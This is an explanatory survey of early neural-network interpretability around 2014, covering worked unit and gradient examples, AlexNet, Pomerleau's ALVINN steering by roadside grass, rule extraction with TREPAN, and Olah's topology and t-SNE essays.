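# Understanding what trained neural networks compute: the early case, around 2014

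## Neural networks around 2014 and what it means to understand one

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through many steps of simple arithmetic. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers that control this arithmetic over many examples until the outputs are mostly right, so nobody has to write down what a dog looks like. In older programs for recognising images and speech, experts chose by hand which properties of the input to measure. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in a review for *Nature*, described how networks that find such properties for themselves had overtaken these programs. By 2012 many of the major speech groups were developing networks, and some already ran in Android phones. Networks had also beaten the records in image recognition. They still made many mistakes. Open Philanthropy's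 *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015), a grant-maker's notes of talks with three machine-learning researchers, reports that the best speech systems got 6 to 7 per cent of words wrong in a quiet room and about 30 per cent in a noisy one.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people specify how a network learns, but not what it learns. Interpretability is the attempt to find out, after training, what the network has learned. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, define an interpretability method as any process that characterises an AI system's computations in terms a human can understand. Interest in the question is older than neural networks' practical success. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks could form units that stood for recognisable properties of the things they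 represented.

### One unit, worked through

The building block of a network is the unit, which many papers call a neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the total, z, through a simple non-linear function. Around 2014 the usual choice was the rectifier, max(0, z), which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The function's output is the unit's activation.

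An example unit, A, takes as input the brightness of two neighbouring pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. Its weights are 2 for the left pixel and −2 for the right, and its bias is −0.5. If the left pixel is at 0.9 and the right at 0.2, the total is 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9, so the activation is 0.9. If the two values are swapped, the total falls to −1.9, which the rectifier turns into 0. Two equal pixels give a total of −0.5, so the activation is again 0. Unit A therefore responds to one feature, a left pixel brighter than the right one by more than 0.25.

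A second unit, B, has the two weights reversed, so it responds when the right pixel is brighter. A third unit, C, adds the activations of A and B with a weight of 1 each. C gives 0.9 for both the original pair and the swapped pair. It responds to a sharp contrast whichever side is brighter, which no single unit reading the two pixels could do. The rectifier makes this possible. Without it, the totals of A and B would always add up to −1, so C would give the same output for every picture.

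A and B form a layer, a group of units at the same stage of the calculation. The list of a layer's activations for one input is its representation of that input. This list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, where the original pair is at (0.9, 0) and the swapped pair is at (0, 0.9). The combination A + B represents the feature "contrast on either side", which neither unit represents alone. A weighted combination like this is a direction in the space. Another direction, A − B, indicates which side the brighter pixel is on.

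### How training sets the weights

Training a real network starts with useless weights and improves them by gradient descent, so nobody chooses them by hand.

The procedure needs a measure of error, such as half the squared difference between the output and the correct answer. For every weight, it then calculates how much the error would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. Together these values form the gradient, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

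Suppose the correct activation of unit A for the original pair were 1.0, so that the output of 0.9 is 0.1 too low. The sensitivity for each weight is the negative of that shortfall times the weight's input: −0.09 for the left weight, −0.02 for the right and −0.1 for the bias. With a step size of 0.1, the left weight moves from 2 to 2.009, the right from −2 to −1.998 and the bias from −0.5 to −0.49. The new activation is 0.9185, a little closer to the target. Training a large network repeats such steps over small batches of examples, adjusting millions of weights at once.

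In a network with many layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it, so backpropagation works backwards from the output. If a small change in x produces twice that change in y, and a small change in y produces three times that change in z, then a small change in x produces six times that change in z. Backpropagation multiplies these factors layer by layer and adds the products where paths meet.

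### Networks for images and for sequences

A unit that took every number in a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels as input would need 154,587 weights, and it would have to learn to recognise an edge separately in each corner. A convolutional network avoids this by applying the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position. Applied along a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2, unit A gives 0, 0, 0, 0.9, which is a map of where its feature occurs. Each layer has many such maps, one per filter. Pooling steps between layers commonly keep only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so a slight shift of the object changes little. LeCun and colleagues described the typical result as a progression from edges to motifs to parts of objects to whole objects.

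Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time, using the same weights at each step to combine the new input with an internal state left over from the previous step. For example, a single unit that adds its input to half its previous activation turns the inputs 1, 0, 0 into the outputs 1, 0.5, 0.25, so a trace of the first input remains in the later steps. In 2015 Open Philanthropy listed speech recognition and predicting the next word in a sentence among the successes of such networks.

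### AlexNet: every number on view

Most of the early image studies looked at AlexNet or a network modeled on it. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. According to *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* (Hsu, 2025), Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house, on a computer with two graphics cards. The share of leading computer vision papers that used neural networks rose from almost none before AlexNet to almost all afterwards.

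The network was trained on 1.2 million labelled images to assign a photograph to one of 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, reprinting their 2012 paper) reports that it had 650,000 units and 60 million parameters (weights and biases). It had five convolutional layers, some followed by pooling, and then three layers in which each unit took input from every unit in the layer below. On test images, its first choice was wrong 37.5 per cent of the time, and its top five choices omitted the correct class 17.0 per cent of the time. These error rates were considerably lower than those of any earlier system.

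Every part of AlexNet can be inspected. The Computer History Museum released the original source code in 2025, and the *alexnet* page of PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers a slightly different trained version for download. Its 61,100,840 parameters take up 233.1 megabytes, or about four bytes each. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes software that displays every activation of a near-copy of AlexNet as it processes images from a webcam. Each layer is small enough to fit on a computer screen.

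Yet the same paper calls such networks black boxes, and both descriptions are fair. Given enough time, anyone could reproduce AlexNet's answer with pencil and paper. At one per second, reading out the parameters would take nearly two years, and doing the roughly 0.7 billion operations needed for one image would take more than twenty-two. The person would then have the label but not know why the network produced it. Size is only part of the difficulty. A weight in a middle layer links one unit to another, and it means little until someone knows what the lower unit responds to, which depends on all the weights beneath it. The weight of 1 between A and C above is easy to interpret only because we already know what A responds to.

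### The gradient with respect to the input

Several of the methods that researchers tried on AlexNet and similar networks calculate how an output would change with each pixel of the image while the weights stay fixed. They do this with backpropagation, which training uses to calculate how the error would change with each weight, by continuing it past the first layer's weights to the image. The result is one number per pixel and colour channel. The number is positive if a little more brightness would raise the output, negative if it would lower it, and near zero if it would make hardly any difference.

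For unit C and the original pair of pixels, the gradient is 2 for the left pixel and −2 for the right, so brightening the left pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02. For the swapped pair, the signs are reversed, although the weights and output are the same. For two equal pixels, the gradient is zero for both because A and B are inactive, even though a large enough change to either pixel would switch C on.

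So a gradient describes the network's behaviour only very close to one input. If the right pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.8, extrapolating from the gradient gives −0.3 for C, but the rectifier stops it at 0. Räuker and colleagues point out that gradient-based explanations hold only as far as this local straight-line approximation does, and that they do not directly establish causes. Within those limits, the gradient has two obvious uses. A saliency map shows the gradient as a picture, marking the pixels to which an output is most sensitive. Activation maximisation changes the image in small steps along the gradient to find an input that strongly excites a chosen unit.

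### Three questions about one photograph

LeCun and colleagues illustrate a convolutional network with a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf. The network gives "Samoyed" a score of 16, "papillon" 5.7 and "white wolf" 0.4. Understanding this result could mean quite different things.

One question is which parts of the photograph produced the high score, such as the muzzle, the coat or the background. The answer applies only to this decision on this image, but it can be useful even without explaining the steps in between. Barez and colleagues therefore separate input attribution, which identifies the inputs that matter, from the study of the computation that links them to the output. In the small network above, attribution for the original pair shows that C depends on the left pixel being bright and the right one dark. This is true for that pair but would be misleading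 as a general account of C.

Another question is what a given unit or direction responds to across all the images the network might be given. Researchers can collect the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, or construct an image that does so. Yosinski and colleagues call the first approach dataset-centric and the second network-centric, and they note that a unit's contribution also depends on the other units in its layer. Suppose a unit is active for every dog and nothing else. Showing that the network uses it to recognise dogs requires a separate test, such as switching the unit off and checking whether dog recognition gets worse. Räuker and colleagues warn that networks contain units whose removal does no harm.

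The most demanding request is for the procedure that the weights carry out. The small network takes the difference in brightness, ignores its sign, doubles it, subtracts 0.5, and outputs zero if the result is negative. This description is enough to work out every gradient and C's response to any pair of pixels. For the Samoyed, a description would include which features the network extracts and how their combination puts the dog so far ahead of the wolf. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that together carry out an identifiable step of such a procedure. The field now known as mechanistic interpretability aims to find these procedures. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes its goal as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. Two networks can compute identical outputs in different ways, so observing outputs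 cannot establish which procedure a network uses. Barez and colleagues therefore ask for interventions that change something inside the network and test whether the output changes as the proposed mechanism predicts.

Why training works is a separate problem from what the trained network computes. In the late 1990s many researchers expected gradient descent to get stuck in poor local minima, which are bad settings of the weights that no small change improves. LeCun and colleagues reported that this rarely happens in large networks, which nearly always reach solutions of similar quality from different starting points. They cited theoretical work on the shape of the error landscape as a likely reason. A complete theory of that landscape could explain why AlexNet's training succeeded without revealing whether the trained network relies on a dog's coat or on the snow behind it. Some later research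 connects the two problems by following particular features and mechanisms as they form during training.

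## Why researchers wanted to look inside, and the alternatives they had

### A driving network that followed the grass

Around 1990 Dean Pomerleau, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a neural network called ALVINN that steered a vehicle from a camera image. *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) describes a network far smaller than AlexNet. Its input was an image of 30 by 32 pixels. All 960 pixels fed each of four hidden units, which sit between input and output, and these fed 30 output units, one for each steering direction from sharp left to sharp right. The network had 3,960 weights, not counting biases. A person drove for a few minutes while backpropagation adjusted the weights to bring the network's steering closer to the driver's.

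Pomerleau trained one such network on two miles of four-lane highway and then let it drive. After about four miles, it reached a bridge with concrete barriers along the edge and swerved sharply, and the safety driver had to take over.

To explain failures of this kind, Pomerleau drew the weights from the pixels to each hidden unit as a picture in the shape of the camera image, with white squares for positive weights and black squares for negative ones. The large weights lay in the upper corners, and those from the centre and bottom were mostly small. During training, the upper left corner had always contained the grass beside the road. The size of that patch was a good guide to steering, because a larger patch meant that the vehicle was further left and needed to turn more to the right. The bridge had no grass. Results on 180 test images fitted this explanation, since the steering error on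 the 32 that showed a guardrail where the grass should have been was more than double the average for the whole set.

Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* (2016) gives a slightly different account, in which Pomerleau found the cause only after extensive tests of how the network responded to visual stimuli. His thesis, which he wrote soon after the event, includes evidence from both the network's responses and its weights, but bases its explanation on the weights.

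The network had also passed a test on those first four miles. The route happened to have no guardrails and very little traffic, so a network that followed the grass would have steered in much the same way as one that followed the lane markings. The exception was when passing cars caused small swerves, which the safety driver tolerated. A longer training drive might not have fixed the fault. Pomerleau pointed out that relying on the grass lowers the error on many miles of ordinary road and raises it on only a few images of bridges, so training could favour relying on the grass even if bridges were included.

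He also tried adding random noise to every pixel, a common remedy for networks that depend too much on quirks of their training examples, but it made the steering worse. The noise hid the thin lane markings but left the big patch of grass visible, so the networks depended on the grass even more. He succeeded by changing whole patches of the training images, mostly towards the upper corners, in three out of every four presentations. A network trained this way crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles before it failed to handle a change in the width of the road.

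### What researchers hoped to gain

Pomerleau gave two reasons for analysing his networks. Understanding how a system works can reveal where it is likely to fail, which matters when a mistake may wreck a vehicle. It is also necessary for improving the system. His experience with noise illustrates the second reason, because without a diagnosis he could only have kept trying remedies. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus later made the same complaint about image networks, whose designers, they thought, had to rely on trial and error.

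Other researchers wanted to learn what the networks had learned. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, compared a trained network to Fermat's note about his last theorem, which announced a wonderful discovery but left out the proof. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), hoped that a network might find relationships in data that nobody had noticed, which people could review if they were put in readable form. Michael Tyka, a biophysicist at Google, described the problem as knowledge that "gets baked into the network, rather than into us". Andrea Vedaldi of Oxford gave Scientific American a medical example. A network trained on old mammograms might detect signs of future breast cancer that no doctor knows about. If nobody could say what the signs were, a healthy woman would have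 to decide about surgery without knowing her risk factor, and doctors would have learned nothing.

People responsible for dangerous equipment had a further reason to look inside, since they need grounds for trusting a system before it fails. Luke Muehlhauser made this case in 2013 in *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of very capable future AI. He wrote that testing a system from the outside gives some confidence in it, but a system that people can inspect allows further checks. He thought this most important where a wrong decision cannot be undone, and especially for artificial general intelligence. He presented this as a common view with open problems, not as a consensus, and suggested that it might justify extra funding for transparent methods and for ways of making opaque ones easier to inspect.

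Michael Nielsen raised a long-term worry in the first chapter of his online textbook, *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, where he asked whether we would understand neural networks at all if they became intelligent.

### Relying on tests, or on proofs

One answer was that nobody needs to look inside a neural network. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Irvine, told Scientific American that people trust their own brains all the time with no idea how they work. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands a full explanation before using anything. But people have long experience of how other people fail. A driving examiner doesn't have to check whether a candidate is steering by the grass beside the road, as someone testing a neural network might.

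Muehlhauser also opened a forum thread, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, where one reader argued that a program that passes serious tests need not pass anything else. The reader added that reading the source code could even do harm, because names and comments suggest what each part is for, and reviewers then skip tests they should run. Another participant replied that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. The sorting procedure quicksort, for example, is fast on almost any list, so testing it on a thousand random lists would reveal no problem, but an attacker who studies the code can construct a rare list that makes it extremely slow. The first reader answered that serious testing would not be random and would soon find such a list. This reader thought the real difficulty was that nobody knows how to test a complex and novel system properly.

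That difficulty is severe for image networks. Even if each of ALVINN's 960 pixels could only be black or white, there would be about 10^289 possible images. A tester can try only a few of them and has to choose them by guessing what might go wrong. A handful of bridge images would have exposed ALVINN's fault, but only if someone had thought to test bridges. Testing works very well when it is obvious what to vary. Pomerleau took another network, trained on a road with no left turns, and showed it roads at many positions and angles. The outputs made it clear that the network would fail on left turns, which the picture of its weights did not. He noted that this approach needs properties that can be varied smoothly, which might be harder to find in tasks such as recognising speech or handwriting.

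Tests can also mislead when they differ from the conditions of use. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), a report on a much later driving network, describes a case where optimising results in simulation made driving on the road worse.

Mathematical proof can cover every input in a given range. In MIRI's *Armando Tacchella on Safety in Future AI Systems*, Tacchella, an Italian computer scientist, explains how he and Luca Pulina did this in 2009 for networks with one hidden layer. They approximated the network with a function that takes ranges of inputs and returns ranges of outputs. If the approximation stayed within the safe limits, so did the real network. If it didn't, they checked whether the real network also broke the limits and, if not, repeated the calculation with a finer approximation.

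For example, suppose the output of unit C in the small network from the previous section must never exceed 2. With both pixels anywhere between 0 and 1, units A and B can each reach 1.5, so a rough calculation allows C to reach 3. This is a false alarm, because A and B are never active together. Splitting each pixel's range at 0.5 gives four combinations to check. In two of them C can reach at most 1.5, and in the other two the rough limit is 1, so the requirement holds for every possible pair of pixel values.

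Such a proof is useful for a controller whose output must stay within bounds. But Tacchella said it gives no insight into which neurons implement which rule. It also requires a precise statement of the correct behaviour, and nobody can define "is a Samoyed" in terms of pixels, which is largely why the task needs a network.

### Decision trees, stored examples and logic

Researchers could also use a method whose results people could read from the start. A decision tree classifies a case through a series of simple tests, such as whether a patient is over 60 and then whether a blood value is above some limit. Anyone can follow the path to the answer. AIhub's *Making decision trees accurate again* (2020) calls such trees the gold standard for accuracy and interpretability before deep learning.

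Decision trees are poorly suited to pixels. An ordinary tree tests one value at a time, so it cannot directly test even unit A's condition, that the left pixel is brighter than the right by more than 0.25. It can test whether the left pixel is above 0.5 and the right below 0.25, which guarantees the condition but misses pairs such as 0.9 and 0.4. More tests would catch more pairs by approximating the slanting boundary in smaller steps, but the tree would have to repeat them all at every other position in the image. Pomerleau gave this as his reason for not using trees. He expected, without testing it experimentally, that they would have to be large and deep, and would probably cope poorly with new roads unless he had a very large number of training images.

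He tried nearest-neighbour matching, in which the system finds the stored image most like the current one and copies the steering that went with it. The explanation for any decision is then the stored image. But the comparison counts every pixel equally, including the irrelevant ones. On a wet day, reflections brightened one side of the road, and the best match was an image taken from a different position, so the system would have steered too sharply to the right.

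Logic-based systems have a different problem, which is getting facts from raw data. People write the systems' knowledge as explicit statements with precise meanings, which others can inspect and sometimes verify. A rule that an animal with a white coat, a pointed muzzle and a curled tail is a Samoyed would be easy to read, but it would be no use on a photo until something had found those features in the pixels. Computer scientists told Scientific American that some transparent techniques may do well when the problem already consists of abstract facts, but are not as good at extracting facts from raw data.

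### Extracting rules from a trained network

If networks were more accurate and rules more readable, it made sense to train a network and then convert it into rules. Towell and Shavlik started from rough rules written by experts. They turned these into a network with units for the named concepts, trained it on examples to correct mistakes in the rules, and extracted the corrected rules. They assumed that each unit was either fully on or fully off, and that training had not changed what it stood for.

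A unit of this kind is on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than some threshold. Suppose that the threshold is 3 and that there are five inputs, P, Q, R, S and T, with weights 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, −2.0 and 0.1. Earlier methods searched for every set of inputs that would guarantee that the unit was on. Here they would find four rules:

- P and Q, but not S
- P and R, but not S
- Q and R, but not S
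- P, Q and R together

The number of sets to consider doubles with each extra input, so five inputs give 32 sets and twenty give more than a million.

Towell and Shavlik's method groups similar weights instead. It replaces the weights of P, Q and R with their average, 2.0. It drops T, because the other inputs can only add up to −2, 0, 2, 4 or 6, and an extra 0.1 never takes the total across the threshold. It then readjusts the threshold if necessary, although here 3 still works. Any two of P, Q and R are enough to turn the unit on if S is off, but all three are needed if S is on. The unit is therefore on when at least 3 of {P, Q, R, not S} are true, which is an M-of-N rule with M = 3 and N = 4.

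The extracted rules were nearly as accurate as the networks on two molecular biology problems, and they matched or beat the rules produced by methods that corrected the experts' rules directly. But the approach depends on inputs with meaningful names. For an image network, an M-of-N rule might be that a unit is on when at least 40 of 90 listed pixels are bright, which could be accurate but not help anyone understand the unit. Units in networks like AlexNet also vary from slightly to strongly active, so treating them as either on or off would discard much of the calculation.

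Craven and Shavlik avoided the second problem by ignoring the network's internal structure. Their algorithm, TREPAN, builds a decision tree that imitates the network's answers. It can have the network classify as many invented cases as it needs, so it doesn't run short of examples as the tree branches, as ordinary tree-building algorithms do. In their experiments, TREPAN used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test, and the tests could be M-of-N rules.

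TREPAN first expands the tree at the end point where doing so could most improve its agreement with the network. It scores each end point by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and network disagree. If 40 per cent of cases reach an end point, with 10 per cent disagreement, the score is 0.04. An end point that 10 per cent of cases reach, with 50 per cent disagreement, scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first. Craven and Shavlik stopped each tree at 15 tests to keep it readable.

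They compared the results with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns a tree directly from the training data. Accuracy is the percentage of new cases classified correctly. Fidelity is the percentage of new cases on which the TREPAN tree gives the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is correct.

| Task | Inputs | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
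|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 |
| Promoters (DNA sites) | 57 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 |
| Congressional voting | 15 | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 |

The TREPAN trees were more accurate than the C4.5 trees on all four tasks, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were incomplete as explanations of the networks, however. On promoters, the tree and the network disagreed on one in seven new cases, and for those cases the tree explains a decision that the network did not make. Even perfect agreement would not show how the network reaches its answers, because TREPAN never examines the network's weights or hidden units.

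Craven and Shavlik wrote that their method, TREPAN, scaled well to problems with many inputs, but their experiments used at most 64, and AlexNet takes about 2,400 times as many. TREPAN also generates its cases by choosing a value for each input separately. This produces a plausible enough patient when the inputs are age and blood pressure, but when they are pixels it produces coloured static, and a network's answers about static are little evidence of how it recognises dogs.

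### How far accuracy and transparency conflict

Muehlhauser's post quotes Nusser's 2009 claim that, in safety-related applications, the most accurate methods, including neural networks, are usually hard to interpret, while trees, rules and simple linear models are usually limited in accuracy. The TREPAN results support this only in part. The network was the most accurate on every task. But in heart disease, where C4.5 trailed the network by 13.5 percentage points, TREPAN recovered 10.8 of them with a tree that was smaller on average than C4.5's. So most of the gap came from how C4.5 had learned its tree, not from what a small tree could express. In protein coding, TREPAN recovered only 1.1 of the 3.8 points.

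The case for simpler models was strongest on tasks like these, where the inputs are already meaningful facts and a simpler model may lose little accuracy. Zoubin Ghahramani of Cambridge told Scientific American that deep learning was the wrong choice for many problems that call for interpretable answers. He pointed out that banks in many countries must by law explain why they refused a loan. In 2009, Hod Lipson and Michael Schmidt had shown that a program called Eureqa could rediscover laws of Newtonian physics from the motion of pendulums. Its formulas usually had about a dozen parameters.

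Users of a readable model also don't need a separate explanation, which could mislead them. In an example on AIhub, a network labeled one photograph of a water bird an eared grebe and another a horned grebe, and one label was wrong. A method related to the saliency map highlighted almost the same area in both photographs, which doesn't explain the error.

Simpler models are not obviously readable, and MIRI's post ends with three open questions about this. Muehlhauser first asked about size. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network (a model that links facts by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but would it still be clearer with 100,000 of each? Size seems to matter well before that, judging by Craven and Shavlik's data. For protein coding, C4.5's decision trees contained 155 tests on average and TREPAN's contained 10. Few people would follow all of a tree with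 155 tests.

He also asked whether the family a method belongs to reliably predicts how transparent it is, since logic and Bayesian networks can express the same probabilistic model. He noted that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept might be no clearer than a large neural network. A decision tree that tests only single pixels would have the same problem.

His last question was how much transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools for viewing it. ALVINN is a good example of what a tool can do. Pomerleau would have learned very little from a list of its 3,840 weights from pixels to hidden units, but laying them out in the shape of the image revealed the grass. The picture makes sense only because those weights start at pixels, which in AlexNet is true only of the first of eight layers.

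## Small networks that can be drawn in full

A network with only two or three units per layer avoids this difficulty, because anyone can plot each layer's representation on paper, with one axis per unit. Chris Olah, a researcher Open Philanthropy later interviewed, wrote about such networks in his April 2014 essay *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*. He thought drawings could completely explain these networks' behaviour and training, and hoped to gain intuitions that would carry over to larger ones.

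Olah looked at what a layer does to all possible inputs at once. Multiplying by the weights rotates, stretches and slants the space of inputs, and adding the biases shifts it. The non-linear function then bends the space. His main example was tanh, an S-shaped function that squeezes all numbers into the range between −1 and 1 while keeping them in order. The output layer can only make a straight cut through the result, which is a line if the last hidden layer has two units and a plane if it has three. The hidden layers therefore have to bend the data until a straight cut separates the classes.

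### Bending a line

In Olah's simplest example, the input is a single number, x. Class A is the interval from −1/3 to 1/3. Class B lies on both sides of it, from −1 to −2/3 and from 2/3 to 1. One hidden unit cannot separate the classes, because its activation only rises or only falls as x increases. A threshold on that activation divides the line at one point, and separating A from B requires dividing it at two.

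Two hidden units solve the problem if one switches on when x passes −1/2 and the other when x passes 1/2. An input belongs to A when only one of them is on. Suitable units are u = tanh(6x + 3) and v = tanh(6x − 3):

| x | Class | u | v | u − v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | B | −0.995 | −1.000 | 0.005 |
| −2/3 | B | −0.762 | −1.000 | 0.238 |
| −1/3 | A | 0.762 | −1.000 | 1.762 |
| 0 | A | 0.995 | −0.995 | 1.990 |
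| 1/3 | A | 1.000 | −0.762 | 1.762 |
| 2/3 | B | 1.000 | 0.762 | 0.238 |
| 1 | B | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

On a plot of u against v, the line of inputs becomes a curve that runs along the bottom of a square and then up its right-hand side. Class A lies around the corner, and the straight line u − v = 1 separates that corner from the rest of the curve. The two-pixel network that detected contrast on either side used the same method with rectifiers, since strong contrast lies at both ends of the range of brightness differences and weak contrast lies in the middle.

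### A disc inside a ring

The two-dimensional version of the problem is harder. Class A is a disc of radius 1/3, and class B is a ring around it with inner radius 2/3 and outer radius 1. Olah claimed that no network can classify every point correctly unless at least one layer has three or more units, however many layers there are. When he trained a network with one hidden layer of two units, it got stuck at 80 per cent accuracy.

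Olah's argument uses topology, the study of properties that don't change when a shape is bent or stretched, such as its number of separate pieces. A homeomorphism is a continuous transformation with a continuous inverse, so it neither tears a shape nor merges any of its points. Olah proves that a layer with as many units as inputs is a homeomorphism if its weight matrix has a non-zero determinant. A non-zero determinant means that multiplying by the weights never sends two points to the same place.

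The proof shows that each of the layer's operations can be reversed. Multiplying by the inverse matrix undoes the matrix multiplication, and subtracting the biases undoes their addition. Because tanh always rises, each output between −1 and 1 comes from exactly one total, and a small change in one means a small change in the other. Every step is therefore a homeomorphism, and so is any stack of such layers. The proof also works for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and for softplus, a smoothed version of the rectifier. It fails for the rectifier, which turns all negative totals into 0 and so merges points.

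If every layer is a homeomorphism, the ring still surrounds the disc after the last layer, although both may be badly distorted. A straight path from a point in the disc must then cross the ring, whatever its direction. So any line with the disc on one side also has part of the ring on that side, and cannot separate the two.

The remaining possibility is a layer whose weight matrix has determinant zero. Such a layer flattens the plane. For example, a layer that drops the vertical coordinate sends both the centre of the disc and the ring point (0, 0.8) to 0. Flattening in any other direction also sends some point of the disc and some point of the ring to the same place, and later layers cannot separate them.

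A third unit makes the problem easy. For example, three tanh units, each with bias 2, and with weights (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866), have activations that add up to at least 2.879 everywhere in the disc and at most 2.853 everywhere in the ring. The layer maps the flat sheet of inputs to a dome in three-dimensional space, with the disc at the top, and a plane can slice off the top without touching the ring.

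### Rectifiers and folding

Olah made his claim about neural networks in general, but his proof did not cover rectifiers, which were already the usual choice. Later work covered them. Johnson proved in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) that a network with at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input cannot even approximate a function that has a closed contour line, such as one running around the disc. The theorem applies to any uniformly continuous activation function that one-to-one functions can approximate. This includes the rectifier, because giving it a very slight slope for negative totals makes it one-to-one. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) includes a related result for rectifiers. The region where such a narrow network's output is positive has either zero or infinite area, so the network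 cannot mark out only a disc.

A rectifier can merge points, but it still cannot make the disc and the ring separable by a line. *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) gives a proof that explains why. In the proof, each point slides in a straight line from its position before the rectifier to its position after it. A rectifier never reverses the order of two numbers, so a disc point and a ring point can meet only at the end of the slide, in which case the network has already failed. Otherwise, the ring still winds once around the centre of the disc, as it did at the start. If a line separated the two, the ring would wind around the centre zero times.

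Folding the plane avoids this problem without adding units. Replacing both coordinates with their absolute values puts all four quarters of the plane on top of one another. The two coordinates then add up to at most 0.47 in the disc and at least 0.67 in the ring, so a line can separate the classes. Unlike a plain layer of two rectifiers, a residual network can fold the plane this way, because it adds a layer's input to its output, and x + 2 max(0, −x) equals the absolute value of x. Researchers introduced residual networks after Olah's essay.

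Ren and Lim tested the three-dimensional version of the problem, in which the two classes are rings linked like a chain. Olah had also described this version. They trained networks with three units per layer, 30 times at each depth. Plain rectifier networks never classified more than 92.8 per cent of new points correctly. At every depth from three to eight layers, the best run of the residual network reached 100 per cent.

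### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

The theorems rule out only perfect classification, and a score of 92.8 per cent may be good enough. Olah described how a network can classify most examples correctly by pulling the classes apart and stretching the tangled part so thin that few examples fall in it. He admitted that someone who cared only about accuracy might not mind. But he suspected that this shortcut would prove a dead end, and he expected it to leave places where a tiny change in the input changes the output sharply. Image classifiers do have such places, but he had no evidence that tangled classes were the cause.

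A network does not always find a solution that exists. Olah trained a network with four hidden layers to separate two slightly entangled spirals. Another multilayer network failed to separate more tightly wound spirals, although it was topologically possible.

He also wondered whether requiring a network to separate classes with a straight cut was too strict. He took convolutional networks that misclassified 1 per cent of handwritten digits, removed the output layer, and classified each digit by the labels of its nearest neighbours in the last remaining layer. The error fell by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. But networks that he trained specifically for this kind of classification had errors of 4 to 5 per cent at best.

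Whether these small examples are relevant to photographs depends on the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural images occupy thin curved surfaces within the space of all possible pixel values. For instance, sliding an object across a picture traces a continuous curve in that space. Olah thought it unlikely that cat images completely surround dog images, but plausible that classes are linked in some higher-dimensional way.

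Ren and Lim looked for links in a standard collection of small photographs. Deer and dogs usually appeared linked, while frogs and ships usually did not. The best network with an activation function that can fold space beat the best of the other networks by 1.2 percentage points at telling deer from dogs, but by only 0.1 at telling frogs from ships. Ren and Lim call this evidence correlational. They had first reduced the images from 3,072 dimensions to three, and loops that are linked after this reduction may not be linked in the original data, because any two loops can be separated in four dimensions.

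### Maps of larger networks

Two of Olah's later essays dealt with data and representations that have too many dimensions to plot. *Visualizing MNIST* (October 2014) used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so it is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Dimensionality reduction places each of these points on a two-dimensional plot.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Four points can all be 1 unit apart in three dimensions, as the corners of a triangular pyramid, but on paper no more than three points can be equally far from one another. If we draw the four as a square with sides of 1, the diagonals are about 1.41. Each method preserves some properties and distorts others. Principal component analysis (PCA) shows the data from the angle that spreads the points out most. Multidimensional scaling keeps all the distances as close as possible to the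 originals.

The method Olah used most was t-SNE, by Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton, whose original article is reproduced in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023). It is designed to keep neighbouring points together. For each point, t-SNE first scores every other point by how close it is, adjusting the scale so that all points have roughly the same number of neighbours. It then places the points on the map and moves them by gradient descent until their neighbours on the map match their original neighbours as well as possible.

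With digits, t-SNE finds groups that mostly correspond to the ten classes. Within the group of ones, the digits even run in order from leaning forwards to leaning backwards. But a map like this is easy to misread:

- The axes and units mean nothing, and the width of a gap between groups is not a measurement.
- Crowded and sparse regions can look alike, because the method evens out the number of neighbours.
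- Gradient descent can get stuck. In one of Olah's maps, a group of sixes kept two groups of zeros apart, and someone without the labels might have taken the zeros for two different kinds of digit.

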